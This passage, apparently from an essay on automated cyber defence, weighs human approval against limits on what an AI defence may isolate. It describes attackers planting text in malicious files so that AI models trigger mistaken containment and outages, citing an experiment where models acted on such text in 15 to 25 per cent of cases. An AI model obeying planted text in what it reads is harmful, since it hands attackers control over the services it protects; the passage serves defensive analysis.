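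The same arithmetic weakens the case for human approval. An approver who has seen hundreds of false alarms will expect the next one to be false, as airline crews did when they disbelieved their stall warnings. If the system is usually right, the approver stops checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research that found this complacency in both experts and novices, even after training, which did little to prevent it. It also points out that people lose practice as automation takes over routine decisions, so the approver would be least prepared for the rare request that falls outside the envelope.

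An attacker might also set off the defence deliberately. If the organisation isolates any server that appears to be copying passwords, an attacker with limited access could make the payment server appear to do so, causing an outage without breaking into that server. Barnes predicts that attackers will plant text in malicious files to provoke mistaken containment. In the experiment, the models acted on details from the most effective kind of planted text in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, so such an attack is plausible. Barnes did not test whether an attacker could use planted text to bring down a chosen service.

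Such an attacker can raise C in the rule above by choosing the busiest day of the year, and can make a false alarm look as convincing as a real one. A threshold based on past false alarms would then be too low. The attacker could also use the shutdown to keep the approver busy while the real attack continues elsewhere.

Requiring human approval does not remove this danger, because an attacker can try to deceive the approver too. Surprise would probably do most harm when a request the attacker has provoked arrives at night, with convincing evidence and little time to decide. Limits on the envelope may offer better protection. An organisation could exclude critical services, cap the number of computers that the defence may isolate in an hour, and have each isolation expire unless a person renews it. The cap limits the damage an attacker can provoke, but a fast attack could keep spreading once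 the defence reaches the cap. Expiry could also reconnect an infected computer if nobody is available to review it.

Whether an action can be reversed is also less clear-cut than the envelope requires. An analyst can reconnect a hospital computer in a minute, but a patient may already have missed a treatment. An account is easy to unlock, but if an automated service was using it to save data, the lock may have caused the only copy to be lost. Organisations should therefore test how long each service takes to restore before adding its isolation to the envelope. They could also hire testers to try to provoke a shutdown, and compare how often they fool the automatic defence with how often they fool an approver who does not know about the test.
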